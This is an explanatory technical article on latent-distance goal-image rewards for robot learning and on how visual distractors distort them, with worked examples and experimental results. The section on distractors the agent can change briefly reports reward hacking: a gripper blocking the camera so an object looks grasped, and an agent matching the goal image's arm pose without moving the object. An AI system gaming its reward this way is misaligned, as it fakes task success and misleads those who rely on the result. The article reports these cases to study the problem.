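# Visual distractors and background variation in latent-distance rewards

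## Rewards measured as distance to a goal image

A goal-image reward is a score that a robot or simulated agent computes by comparing its current camera image with an image of the desired result. Usually, a neural network called the encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its latent, and the score rises as the two latents get closer. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses the negative of this latent distance as the reward. Planning methods, which search through imagined courses of action before the agent moves, minimise the distance directly.

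Cameras also record distractors, which are visible things that vary without bearing on the task, such as the lighting, the cloth on the table, or people walking behind the robot. A distractor that changes the latent can also change the reward, even though the agent is no closer to or further from its goal.

### Setting a task with a picture

The older way to specify a task is to write the reward as a formula over known quantities, such as a block's coordinates or a robot's joint angles. A simulator provides these directly, but on a real robot somebody has to measure them. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists devices that engineers have built for this purpose, each for one task: a thermal camera or a scale to judge pouring, motion capture to follow a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Sometimes it is also unclear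 which quantities to measure. *Perceptual Reward Functions* (2016), an early proposal to reward visual similarity to a goal, gives the example of a robot that has to form figures, where a programmer would need to define "correct" separately for every figure.

To specify a task with a goal image, a person arranges the scene and photographs it. A new task needs only a new photograph, and *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) points out that it doesn't need a new reward predictor.

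Goal images are convenient, but a photograph shows far more than the person intends to specify. Xie and colleagues object that it captures a single instance of success, when the person usually has a whole class of outcomes in mind. One of their tasks is to put a fork to the right of a plate. A photograph of the result also shows where the plate is on the table, where the robot's arm stopped and how bright the room was, and nothing in it indicates that only the fork's position relative to the plate matters.

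### From pixels to latents

The most direct way to compare two pictures is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and add them up. Suppose a ball covers 20 pixels of a grey 64-by-64 image, each one unit brighter than the background. If the ball does not overlap its goal position, exactly 40 pixels differ between the current image and the goal image, and the squared distance is 40. This is true whether the ball is just beside the goal or on the far side of the image, so the distance gives the agent no hint about which way to move. If the ball is exactly on the goal but the whole current image is 0.1 units brighter, all 4,096 pixels differ by 0.1 and the squared distance is 40.96, which is a worse score than the agent got for missing the goal under the original light.

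Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, plotted pixel distance along a successful run in a simulated maze. The distance was again roughly constant, with some noise, until the agent was close to the goal. Even at the goal it never fell to zero, because no two frames matched exactly. *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) calls rewards based purely on pixel errors "meaningless" and measures squared distance between learned features instead.

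The best-known early system of this kind is RIG, short for reinforcement learning with imagined goals, which Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. Its encoder is one half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image into a latent and the second redraws the image from it. The reward is

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

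where s is the current image, g the goal image, e the encoder, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The best possible reward is zero. Nair and colleagues start from a more general version in which a matrix gives some latent dimensions more weight than others, but they found that equal weights worked better in practice. The "imagined goals" of the name are latents that the agent draws at random and practises reaching, so that it is ready for whatever photograph a user later supplies.

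Other reward functions use the same distance. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of goal-setting agents, distinguishes a dense reward, which increases steadily as the distance shrinks, from a sparse one, which is 1 when the distance is below a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. Neither includes a term for relevance to the task. If the latent dimensions are weighted equally, a difference of a given size counts the same whether a block or a shadow caused it, so the encoder must distinguish the two.

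### One planning cycle

RIG learns a policy, a rule that maps the current latent and the goal latent to an action. Much current work skips the policy and plans with a latent world model, which consists of an encoder and a predictor that computes the next latent from the current latent and an action. Two such models recur throughout the research on distractors. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large and varied collection of images, as its encoder, and keeps it frozen while training only the predictor. Its designers conjectured that DINOv2's features would make the model robust with less data from the task. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together from pixels, with one loss term for prediction and another that keeps the latents from all becoming alike. DINO-WM represents an image as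 a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 384 numbers for each, about 75,000 in all, while LeWorldModel uses 192 numbers for the whole image.

Both learn from recorded trajectories of images and actions, without rewards, and both plan with the same cost:

C = ‖ẑ − e(g)‖²

Here ẑ is the latent the model predicts for the end of a candidate action sequence. One cycle, with the settings Maes and colleagues use for LeWorldModel, runs as follows.

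1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal image into latents.
2. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences at random, each 25 actions long. For each candidate the predictor starts from the current latent and steps forward five actions at a time, feeding its own output back in, until it arrives at a final latent.
3. The planner computes the cost of every candidate.
4. It keeps the 30 cheapest, fits a new random distribution to them, and draws another 300 from that. After 30 such rounds on the hardest-searched task, or 10 on the others, it settles on the average of the last distribution. This search procedure is the cross-entropy method.
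5. The agent carries out the 25 actions, takes a new picture, and the cycle begins again.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the cycle to a robot. It sums absolute differences where the others sum squares, and the robot performs only the first action before it plans again. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach as a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller.

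In step 3, only the latent distance separates a good plan from a bad one, a point that *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) makes about this whole family of planners. The distance compares the encoded goal image with a prediction, since the agent has not yet taken any picture of the outcome being scored. A distractor can therefore affect the score through the latent of the current image, the prediction of what happens next, or the latent of the goal.

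Latent distance also has faults unrelated to distractors. Florensa and colleagues observe that RIG's latents do not reflect how many actions lie between two states. Two positions on either side of a wall can look alike but be many actions apart. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which every prediction is exact and the search always finds the best short plan, yet the agent never moves. An encoder that handled lighting or backgrounds better would not help, because the only route to the goal begins by leading away from it, so standing still always scores best.

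### The recurring tasks

Five simulated tasks appear again and again in tests of these planners.

- In Push-T, a dot on a flat canvas pushes a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation.
- In Two-Room, a dot travels from one room to another through the single door in the wall between them; Zhou and colleagues use a close relative that they call Wall.
- In PointMaze, a ball with realistic momentum rolls through a maze under forces that the agent applies.
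- In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves in a plane, and in the version that both planners use the entire arm has to match the pose in the goal image.
- In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm in a three-dimensional scene picks up a cube and sets it down at a target location.

### A formal definition of a distractor

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, illustrate exogenous distractors with a walk in a park. An agent follows a path beside a pond and receives camera images. Its position on the path depends on its actions. The ducks, ripples and sunlight also change, often in orderly ways, but they would change in the same way if the agent stood still.

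Write c for the part of the world's state that actions affect and u for the part that evolves by itself (Efroni and colleagues call them endogenous and exogenous). If a is the action and a prime marks the next moment, the definition requires that

P(c′, u′ | c, u, a) = P(c′ | c, a) · P(u′ | u)

The action appears only in the first factor, so the agent cannot move the ducks. That factor does not include the uncontrollable part u, so the ducks cannot obstruct the agent either. The two parts start out independent of each other, and only the image is drawn from c and u jointly.

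Efroni and colleagues also assume that no two states of the world produce the same image. Some function therefore recovers c from the image regardless of u. If an encoder computed this function, changes in u would not affect its latent distances. Such an encoder always exists in this setting, but the difficulty is learning it from images that mix c and u.

This definition is stricter than an earlier version in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which lets the uncontrollable part influence the controllable part, as when wind pushes a drone but the drone cannot affect the wind. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) adopts the strict form and notes the difference. Researchers still use the strict form; *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), for example,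 applies it to learning actions from video.

An uncontrollable factor can still be relevant to the task, and a controllable one can be irrelevant. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) studies problems in which factors outside the agent's control affect the reward. A traffic light is one such factor, since a driver cannot change it but must respond to it. Conversely, the target in OGBench-Cube is a position for the cube and, as *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) notes, leaves the arm's configuration free. A goal image, however, shows the arm in a particular configuration. Even if the encoder kept all of c and none of u, the reward would still penalize the agent for holding its arm differently from the image.

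### Three distinctions between distractors

A fixed distractor, such as the colour of a tablecloth, stays the same throughout an episode (one attempt at the task) and differs between episodes. In the notation above, u keeps its first value until the episode ends. A changing distractor, such as a video playing behind the robot, gives u a new value from frame to frame. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for testing visual control, includes both kinds for its walking and running tasks. Its static setting has a still background image and a fixed camera, while its dynamic setting has a background video and a moving camera. A world model's predictor can copy a fixed background forward, but it must either forecast a video or leave it out of the latent.

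It matters just as much whether the variation was present during training. Ortiz and colleagues put distractors into the training data, so an encoder can learn that backgrounds change while the task stays the same. The software platform in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) makes it easy to test unseen changes, which appear only at test time. An experimenter can train a model on the ordinary version of Push-T and then alter the colours, lighting, textures or shapes when the model has to plan. An encoder that fails on familiar distractors still represents them despite training data that could have taught it to ignore them. Failure on an unseen change is different because training never determined what the encoder should output.

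The last distinction, which applies only to goal images, is whether the goal image contains the same distractor as the current image. In the LeWorldModel evaluation, the start and goal are two frames of one recorded trajectory, so a background that is fixed within that trajectory appears in both. The backgrounds would differ if a user had photographed the goal a week earlier, under another lamp and with another cloth on the table. A changing distractor causes a mismatch even within one trajectory, because the goal image contains one frame of the distractor video, and that frame may never appear again. A benchmark can therefore vary its backgrounds between episodes without testing whether the planner can reach a goal photographed against a different background.

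## How an irrelevant change alters the distance

Suppose that a latent is the sum of two contributions, one from the task and one from everything else in the picture:

z = f(x) + h(b)

Here x is whatever the task concerns, such as a block's position, and b is the background, which for now stands for every distractor in view. Real encoders are not this tidy, but the sum makes it possible to work out what a distractor can do to a reward. Write Δf for the difference between the current value of f and its value in the goal image, and Δh for the same difference in h. The squared latent distance is then

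‖Δf + Δh‖² = ‖Δf‖² + 2 Δf·Δh + ‖Δh‖²

The first term is the distance the user meant to specify, and the last depends only on the background. The middle term is a dot product that depends on both. It is zero whenever the two contributions are at right angles, as they are when task and background occupy separate coordinates of the latent.

### A mismatch that stays constant

If the background matches the one in the goal image, Δh is zero and only the first term remains. The reward will then be correct even if most of the encoder's latent represents the background.

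If the background differs from the goal's by a constant amount, in a coordinate of its own, it adds the same amount to every squared distance. For example, with a latent (x, b), a goal at (0, 0) and a current background of b = 2, the states x = 0, 1 and 2 have squared distances of 4, 5 and 8 instead of 0, 1 and 4. Their order is unchanged, so a planner that keeps the 30 candidates with the smallest squared distances keeps the same 30. A sparse reward, such as the one that *Wish you were here* (2021) uses for dexterous manipulation, fares much worse. With a threshold of 1, an agent in this example would never receive any reward, because its distance is 2 even at x = 0. RIG's reward, the negative of the unsquared distance, falls between these two. Moving from x = 1 to x = 0 improves it by only 0.24 (from −2.24 to −2) instead of 1, so the agent has a weaker signal to learn from.

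When task and background share a latent coordinate, a constant background mismatch moves the optimum. Let z = x + 0.5b, with the goal at x = 0 and b = 0, and let the current background be b = 1. The cost is (x + 0.5)², which is 0.25 at the true goal and 0 at x = −0.5. A perfect planner with a perfect model would therefore stop half a unit short of the goal or half a unit past it, depending on which side it came from, with the zero cost expected at the goal. In a latent with many coordinates, a mismatch usually both moves the optimum and adds a constant to the cost. If f is linear, the part of Δh that lies along directions in which the task state can also move the latent moves the optimum, and the rest adds only a harmless constant.

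### A distractor that changes, or that the agent can change

Suppose two states are at distances 1 and 4 from the goal when the lighting matches the goal image. If a lamp is on when the agent visits the first state and raises its distance to 6, but is off when the agent visits the second, the worse state gets the higher reward. This can happen even if the lamp has its own latent coordinate. The harm to a learned policy depends on whether the lighting is related to the state. A lamp that flickers at random slows learning, but the noise it adds averages out over many visits. If a shadow always falls near the goal, its effect does not average out, and the agent learns to avoid that place.

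A planner is less exposed to this because all the candidates in one planning cycle start from the same picture. The lamp adds the same amount to each candidate's distance, unless the predictor wrongly forecasts different lighting for different actions. A distractor in separate coordinates should therefore not change how the candidates rank within a cycle.

Finally, the agent may be able to alter the distractor. Take z = x + 0.5b again, with the object at x = 1 and the goal at 0. An agent that can bring b to −2 gets z = 0 and the highest possible reward, although the object has not moved. The strict definition of an exogenous distractor excludes this case, but the agent can control many irrelevant things in an image, above all the robot itself. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) criticizes a reward based on the angle between latents because it depends on matching the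 whole goal image, and so puts a large weight on the robot's position as well as the objects'. An agent could collect part of such a reward by posing its arm as in the goal image. The paper's alternative is to learn how many time steps separate two images, which reduces the weight on the arm's pose because the arm can change it in very few steps.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives an example of reward hacking in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that the object looked grasped. That reward was not a latent distance, but a latent distance also depends entirely on the camera image.

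### When a latent really is a sum

The additive picture is exact under certain conditions. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied the training recipe behind LeworldModel, which pulls the latents of neighbouring frames together while forcing the latents as a whole into a standard Gaussian distribution. They assumed a world of independent Gaussian variables that all persist from frame to frame to the same degree, and a latent with exactly as many dimensions as the world has variables. Under these assumptions, they proved that the best possible encoder recovers every variable, up to a rotation.

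Because a rotation leaves distances unchanged, the squared latent distance is the sum of the squared differences in all the variables, which for Klindt and colleagues include colour and lighting. Task and background occupy separate coordinates, so a constant background mismatch would only add a constant to the squared distance. But a change in lighting counts exactly as much as an equal change in position, when each is measured relative to its usual range.

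Recorded robot data do not satisfy the assumptions. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on pictures of the Reacher arm. With artificial Gaussian motion, a linear function of the arm's two joint angles accounted for up to 95% of the variation in the latents. With trajectories from a trained agent, it accounted for at most 50%, and the encoders recovered one joint better than the other.

Even in an exactly additive latent, irrelevant coordinates can drown out the task by sheer number. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, define the "metric leverage" of a latent direction as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random latents, which is twice its variance. They then construct a latent of n coordinates in which k encode the task, shrunk by a factor α, and the others vary independently of it. The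 squared distance is an irrelevant part plus α² times the task distance, and its correlation with the task distance is

(1 + (n − k) / (α⁴k))^(−1/2)

With 192 coordinates, as in LeWorldModel, and 5 of them for the task, the correlation is only 0.16 even when the task coordinates are not shrunk (α = 1), and it falls to 0.04 when they are halved (α = 0.5). In both cases, a linear decoder can still recover the task state perfectly by dividing by α. We therefore learn little about whether the distance depends on the block's position by testing whether the latent contains it.

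LeWorldModel's training encourages something like the α = 1 case. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) points out that the loss term that prevents collapse pushes all directions toward the same variance, including those that carry no signal, which fill with noise. The planner's cost then depends partly on directions unrelated to the goal.

### Measuring the effect of outside objects

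Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, measured how much of a latent's variation comes from things other than the agent. Their system, FactorWorld, starts with recordings that only a simulator can provide. In each scene, they pair each of four agent trajectories with each of four trajectories of the outside objects, producing 16 time-aligned recordings. Two recordings can therefore share the agent's motion and differ only in the motion of the objects, or the reverse. The scenes come from MiniGrid, a small grid world with walls and a randomly moving blue ball, and from two driving simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA, where the outside objects are other vehicles.

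The basic measurement compares three versions of a scene: one in which nothing moves, one in which only the agent moves, and one in which only the outside objects move. The squared change in the latent from the first version to the second measures the effect of the agent's movement, and the squared change from the first to the third measures the effect of the objects' movement.

| Environment | Change due to agent | Change due to outside objects | Ratio | Ratio after projection |
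|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 164.8 | 62.2 | 0.38 | 0.022 |
| MetaDrive | 372.5 | 183.5 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| CARLA | 371.8 | 34.3 | 0.09 | 0.012 |

These are squared distances, so in MiniGrid the ball's motion moves LeWorldModel's latent about 61% as far as the agent's does. The ratios depend on how much each thing happened to move, so they don't measure sensitivity per unit of motion. The MetaDrive figure is the least certain. Shi and colleagues took it from a checkpoint that also serves as their "JEPA" baseline. When they measured the effect of changing the traffic pattern or the agent's trajectory, instead of comparing motion with stillness, the traffic moved the latent only about 3% as far as the agent did. In CARLA the same comparison gave 14% for LeWorldModel and 37% for DINO-WM, so irrelevant changes affect pretrained features too.

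Whether the other vehicles are distractors depends on the definition of success. In these tests a car succeeds by reaching the goal region, and collisions don't count against it. If it also had to avoid collisions, it would need the information that the projection removes.

The last column of the table shows the ratio after Shi and colleagues passed the frozen latent through a learned projection meant to keep only the agent's part. In MiniGrid, the projection reduced the agent's contribution from 164.8 to 51.6 and the ball's much further, from 62.2 to 1.2. It helped less on another JEPA encoder in MiniGrid, where the ratio fell only from 0.42 to 0.38.

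The full method splits the latent into three codes, for the fixed scene, the agent and the outside objects. A network estimates the scene code and subtracts its contribution, and two further networks extract the other codes from what is left. The training loss penalises any change in the agent's code when only the objects' trajectory differs, with an extra penalty on the worst such change. The same penalties apply to the objects' code when only the agent's trajectory differs. A constant code would incur no penalty, so further terms require each code to predict the position and movement of its own subject. The method therefore needs both the crossed recordings and labels for position and movement. The separation is incomplete, since adding the agent's code still reduced the error in predicting the ball's state by 14% in MiniGrid.

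### Stable rankings and successful plans

Shi and colleagues used the same MiniGrid setup to test whether distractors reorder plans. In 50 scenes, they held the agent's state, the goal image and 300 candidate action sequences fixed and changed only the outside object. Under the ordinary latent distance, 19% of candidate pairs swapped order, and the planner chose the same first action in only 40% of cases. An additive latent with the ball in separate coordinates would have produced no swaps, because every candidate's score would have changed by the same amount. So either the ball and the agent share coordinates, they combine non-additively, or the ball affects the model's predictions of the agent.

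With the projected latent, 5% of pairs swapped places and the first action agreed in 90% of cases. In a separate run of 50 episodes, however, the planner reached the goal 6 times with the projected latent and 10 times with the ordinary one. This gap is too small to show that the projection harms planning, but there is no sign that it helps. Shi and colleagues explain that a planner can consistently prefer an action that makes little progress. The additive model leads to the same conclusion, because removing Δh leaves ‖Δf‖², which can be a poor guide in a maze with walls even without any disturbance.

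For this reason, FactorWorld's main planner does not use latent distance. It reads the agent's pose, the goal's location and the walls from the latent, builds a map, and searches the map for the shortest path. The agent's separate code corrects the pose reading, and all three separate codes together correct the goal and wall readings. With the undivided latent alone, this planner succeeded in 78.8% of MiniGrid episodes, compared with 13.6% for a cross-entropy search using the same latent, although the two systems also differ in supervision and computation. Adding the corrections raised success to 82.4%.

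That gain of 3.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to 7.76, so the true gain may be zero. A further test casts doubt on its source. Success stayed at 82.4% when Shi and colleagues gave the planner the outside-object code from a different episode, and it was 81.5% when they replaced the code with zeros. The planner was evidently not relying on correct information in that code, though it still had access to information about the ball through the undivided latent. On the driving tasks, success was already above 97% and the corrections added less than half a point. FactorWorld also reached between 91.7% and 100% on Two-Room, Reacher, Push-T and OGBench-Cube, but it used controllers built for each task and trained on extra labels, so those scores are hard to attribute to the handling of distractors.

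An early version of the method tested additivity more directly. It rebuilt the full latent as a sum of contributions from the three codes, while a control of nearly equal size fed all three codes into one network. On the combinations of agent and ball trajectories that supplied the codes, the sum had a slightly lower mean squared error than the control (0.132 against 0.141). On combinations held out from that step, its error was higher (0.193 against 0.172). The two versions also extract their codes differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of summing, but if the latent were truly additive, the sum should have been more accurate on new combinations.

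### One change at a time in Push-T

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined LeWorldModel's distance on Push-T by re-rendering 4,000 scenes with only one thing changed. Shifting the T-shaped block by one pixel moved the latent by 0.82 on average, and shifting the agent's dot by one pixel moved it by 0.28. For comparison, the median distance between two unrelated scenes was 19.7.

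They then took pairs of scenes and copied one element from one scene into the other. Copying the block's position and angle reproduced 99% of the mean squared distance between the scenes, while copying the agent's position reproduced 44%. The distance therefore mostly reflects what matters in this task, where the block has to reach the goal. But the two shares add up to 143%. If the latent were a sum of contributions from the block and the agent, and the two were placed independently, their sum would average 100%. Copying only the block's position reproduced 90%, and copying only its angle reproduced 61%, which also add up to far more than the 99% from copying both.

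Saturation explains much of the excess. Shifting the block by 16 pixels moved the latent 59% as far as swapping the whole scene did, and shifting it by 32 pixels moved the latent 88% as far. After that, any other change can add little distance. The direction in which the latent moves also changes as the block moves farther. After 2 to 4 pixels, the latent was still moving almost in the direction of its first small step (a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.93), but after 32 pixels the similarity had fallen to 0.28. The cross term 2 Δf·Δh therefore depends on the block's position, so the same background change could make some positions look better and others worse.

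Because the latent distance saturates, it is informative near the goal but nearly flat far from it. This also changes the meaning of an earlier result. Hu and colleagues ranked pairs of frames by latent distance and by distance in the task state. On Push-T, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.13 for LeWorldModel, against 0.70 for DINO-WM, which suggested that the block hardly affected LeWorldModel's latent distance. Bhosikar and colleagues found a similarly low correlation over all pairs, but 0.41 among the closest 5% and 0.57 among the closest 0.1%. Far from the goal, real differences between candidates' distances are small, so a distractor presumably needs to add very little to reverse them. Nobody has yet extended this explanation to OGBench-Cube, where Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.00.

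### Noise and a shifted floor

Faint random noise has almost no effect on this model. When Bhosikar and colleagues changed every pixel value of the goal image by a random amount of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, Push-T success was 87.7%, compared with 87.0% without noise. Success also barely changed on Two-Room, Reacher and OGBench-Cube. The noise moved the latent by at most 0.42, about half as far as moving the block by one pixel did.

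Stronger noise does lower success. Huo, Song and Luo (2026), in *Flow-JEPA*, added a patch of noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the background, away from the agent and the objects. LeWorldModel's mean success over four tasks fell from 86% to 67%. On Push-T they shrank the patch because the full-size one left the planner close to random performance.

A coherent change can be harmful even when it looks trivial. Reacher's arm moves above a chequered floor, and Bhosikar and colleagues redrew the scenes with a program that placed the squares slightly differently from the training images. With the arm in the same pose, the latent of the redrawn image lay 223 squared units from that of the original. Rotating the arm by 0.4 radians, eight times the tolerance for success, moved the latent by only 193. When they used the redrawn image as the goal, success fell from 56% to 27%. The simulator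 judges success by the arm's true angles, and the planner uses only the order of the costs, so adding the same amount to every cost could not have caused the fall. The shifted floor must have changed which arm poses looked closest to the goal.

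## Reconstructing the whole scene

How much of the background ends up in a latent depends on the encoder's training. RIG and its early successors trained an autoencoder by reconstruction. The autoencoder's second network, the decoder, redraws each image from its latent, and training reduces the difference between the original image and the redrawn one.

### The case for redrawing the image

If a decoder can redraw an image from its latent, the latent must still contain everything visible in the image, including whatever the task turns out to concern. This is valuable for a general-purpose robot, because its designers don't know which photographs users will give it. Reconstruction also needs no extra supervision. Nair and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning representations relied on supervision such as the true reward, expert trajectories, human demonstrations or a pretrained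 object detector. RIG needs only images, which the robot can start collecting by moving at random.

A variational autoencoder also gives latent distance a probabilistic meaning. Its encoder maps each image to a Gaussian distribution over latents, and the goal's latent becomes more probable under that distribution as the distance to it shrinks. An ordinary autoencoder lacks this property, and Nair and colleagues found that using distances in its latent space as rewards often produced no meaningful behaviour.

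The argument about lost information applies to distractors too. A decoder can reconstruct two different images correctly only if their latents differ, whether the images differ in the position of a block or the pattern of a curtain. Latents that allowed perfect reconstruction would therefore include information about every distractor. Real reconstructions are imperfect, so which distractors the latents include depends on which errors training allows.

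### Why every pixel counts equally

For an image s, a variational autoencoder minimises

L = −E[log p(s | z)] + β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | s) is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs, z is a random draw from it, and p(s | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second measures how far q is from a fixed standard Gaussian p(z), which in effect penalises the information that the latent carries about the image. β sets the weight of this second penalty. After training, RIG uses the mean of q as the latent.

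RIG's decoder gives each pixel its own probability once the latent is known, so the first term is a sum over pixels:

log p(s | z) = Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | z)

The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally. To give the block more weight than the curtain, someone would have to label the block's pixels, and the method is meant to avoid that kind of labelling.

Suppose a video covers 90% of a 64-by-64 image, or 3,686 of its 4,096 pixels, and the other 410 show a ball on a table that never changes. The video would account for 90% of the error if the decoder were equally wrong everywhere, but the decoder can memorize the table, so assume the table adds no error. Suppose also that the ball covers 20 pixels, each brighter than the table by one unit. Squared error is simpler than RIG's loss but also adds up over pixels. By this measure, leaving out the ball adds 20 to the error, while drawing the video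 with a typical error of 0.2 units per pixel adds 3,686 × 0.04, or about 147. Training could therefore reduce the total error as much by cutting the video's squared error by 14% as by drawing the ball perfectly.

Whether a short latent includes the ball's position depends on how much reconstruction error each number in the latent can remove. The position takes two numbers, which remove 10 units each. If ten broad patterns, such as overall brightness or a colour cast, account for 120 of the video's 147 units, each pattern's number removes 12 on average, and a ten-number latent minimises error by encoding the patterns and leaving out the ball. If the 147 units are spread evenly over 100 unrelated patterns, encoding each one removes only about 1.5 units, so the latent includes the ball. A simple, coherent distractor such as a lamp is therefore more likely to displace task information than fine,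 disorderly detail is. Even when the latent includes the ball, the numbers that describe the video still affect the latent distance.

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for linear encoders and decoders in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. Their data have informative and noise components, all at right angles to each other. Training may also corrupt each input and require the decoder to restore the original. Without corruption, the encoder discards the noise only if the strongest noise component has less variance than the weakest informative one. If that noise component has more variance, the encoder keeps it however many images it trains on. A model trained with labels, however, learns to ignore the noise if it has enough data.

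Corruption helps if it resembles the distractor. When the distractor has four times the variance of the weakest informative component, training must add variation of the same kind with more than three times the distractor's variance. The theorem also implies that reconstruction needs less carefully chosen corruption than joint-embedding methods when distractors are weak, but more carefully chosen corruption when they are strong. Joint-embedding methods bring the latents of two altered copies of an image together.

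Van Assel and colleagues found the same pattern for strong distractors in deep networks. They measured classification accuracy on photographs degraded by pixelation, noise or blur. From the mildest to the most severe degradation, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a network trained by reconstruction, and by 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding networks. Classification accuracy is only indirect evidence about latent distance, because a classifier can learn to ignore some of the latent's dimensions.

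### CC-RIG: separating what stays constant

RIG has another problem when scenes vary, because its randomly drawn practice goals may not fit the current scene. A robot with a blue puck in front of it may try to move a red one. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with CC-RIG (context-conditioned RIG), whose autoencoder has two codes, one for what stays constant during an episode and one for what changes.

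1. The robot records episodes of random actions.
2. A context encoder turns the first image of an episode, s₀, into a context code c. A decoder redraws s₀ from c alone.
3. A separate encoder turns a later image s from the same episode into a code z, with the context as an additional input. Another decoder redraws s from z and c together.
4. Training minimises the loss −E[log p(s | z, s₀)] + β · KL(q(z | s, s₀) ‖ p(z)) − log p(s₀ | c). The middle term charges for information in z, while information in c is free. The cheapest solution puts the puck's colour, the table and the lighting into c, and leaves z to carry only what the first image can't supply, such as the puck's new position.
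5. To set a practice goal, the agent draws a random code z_g and attaches the current episode's c. The imagined goal then shows the puck that is actually present, in a new place.
6. The reward is the negative distance between (z, c) and (z_g, c). The context codes are identical and cancel, which leaves −‖z − z_g‖.

When a user supplies a goal image, CC-RIG encodes it with the current episode's first image as context. If the two codes separate as intended, a fixed distractor adds nothing to the distance, however much of the image it covers.

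In a simulated pushing task where the puck had a random colour in each episode, RIG never improved on its initial random policy, while CC-RIG came close to the performance of an agent given the true positions. In a navigation task with 15 wall arrangements and a randomly coloured dot, CC-RIG learned more slowly than the agent given true positions but eventually approached its performance. RIG stopped improving while its performance was still poor.

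Nair and colleagues then trained a Sawyer robot arm to push objects around a bin. The training data consisted of about three hours of interaction with 20 objects, one at a time, followed by a small amount of practice with the learned policy. They tested CC-RIG on those objects and on new ones.

| Final distance from the goal | RIG | CC-RIG | CC-RIG, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object position (cm) | 17.1 ± 8.2 | 14.0 ± 6.9 | 11.5 ± 2.9 |
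| Object position in the image (pixels) | 93.9 ± 41.7 | 56.8 ± 34.5 | 53.1 ± 24.9 |
| Distance in CC-RIG's latent | 2.37 ± 0.97 | 1.66 ± 0.63 | 1.51 ± 0.71 |
| Distance in an ordinary autoencoder's latent | 2.41 ± 0.93 | 2.17 ± 0.88 | 1.91 ± 0.87 |

The distances in centimetres are medians over only 10 runs per method, so a gap of 3 cm is weak evidence. The gap in pixels is based on 40 runs and is much too large to be chance. CC-RIG was still far from precise, with a median miss of 14 cm. Because CC-RIG changes both the practice goals and the distance, these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from a reward that ignores the background.

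### What CC-RIG does with a changing distractor

CC-RIG's loss only separates what the first image reveals from what it doesn't. Nair and colleagues describe the resulting representation as capturing what the robot can control and ignoring what it can't, such as lighting. This description is accurate when the lighting stays constant throughout an episode, but not when a video plays behind the robot. Because the decoder can't redraw the video's later frames from the first image, training pushes the video into z, even though the robot can't control it. The video then affects the reward just as it would in RIG. The practice goals would also include particular frames of the video, which the robot can't produce.

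The Sawyer experiment also handled lighting episode by episode. To prepare the system for different times of day, Nair and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the paired first and later images during training. The model's generated images kept the brightness of the first image, so the context code had evidently come to encode brightness. If a lamp were switched on halfway through an episode, the first image would not show its light, and z would have to encode the change.

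A goal image taken in a different setting causes a similar problem. In training, both images in a pair always come from the same episode and show the same tablecloth. If the goal image shows a different tablecloth, the current context cannot account for it, and the encoder's training data contained no such mismatch. CC-RIG therefore handles fixed distractors reliably only when the goal image contains the same ones.

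### Backgrounds the encoder has never seen

Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, measured how unseen changes to a scene affect a reconstruction-based reward. They used Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG that gives rare images more weight when training its autoencoder and choosing practice goals. Like RIG, it uses the plain latent distance as the reward. They also developed a modified version of Skew-Fit, called PA-SF. For each of four simulated robot-arm tasks, they trained the agent in three scenes with different backgrounds, desk surfaces and object appearances, then tested it in new scenes, some with videos in the background. The table gives the average final error, as an angle for the door task and a distance for the others.

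| Task | Skew-Fit, new scenes | PA-SF, new scenes | Skew-Fit trained in a single scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Open a door | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Push | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| Pick up | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

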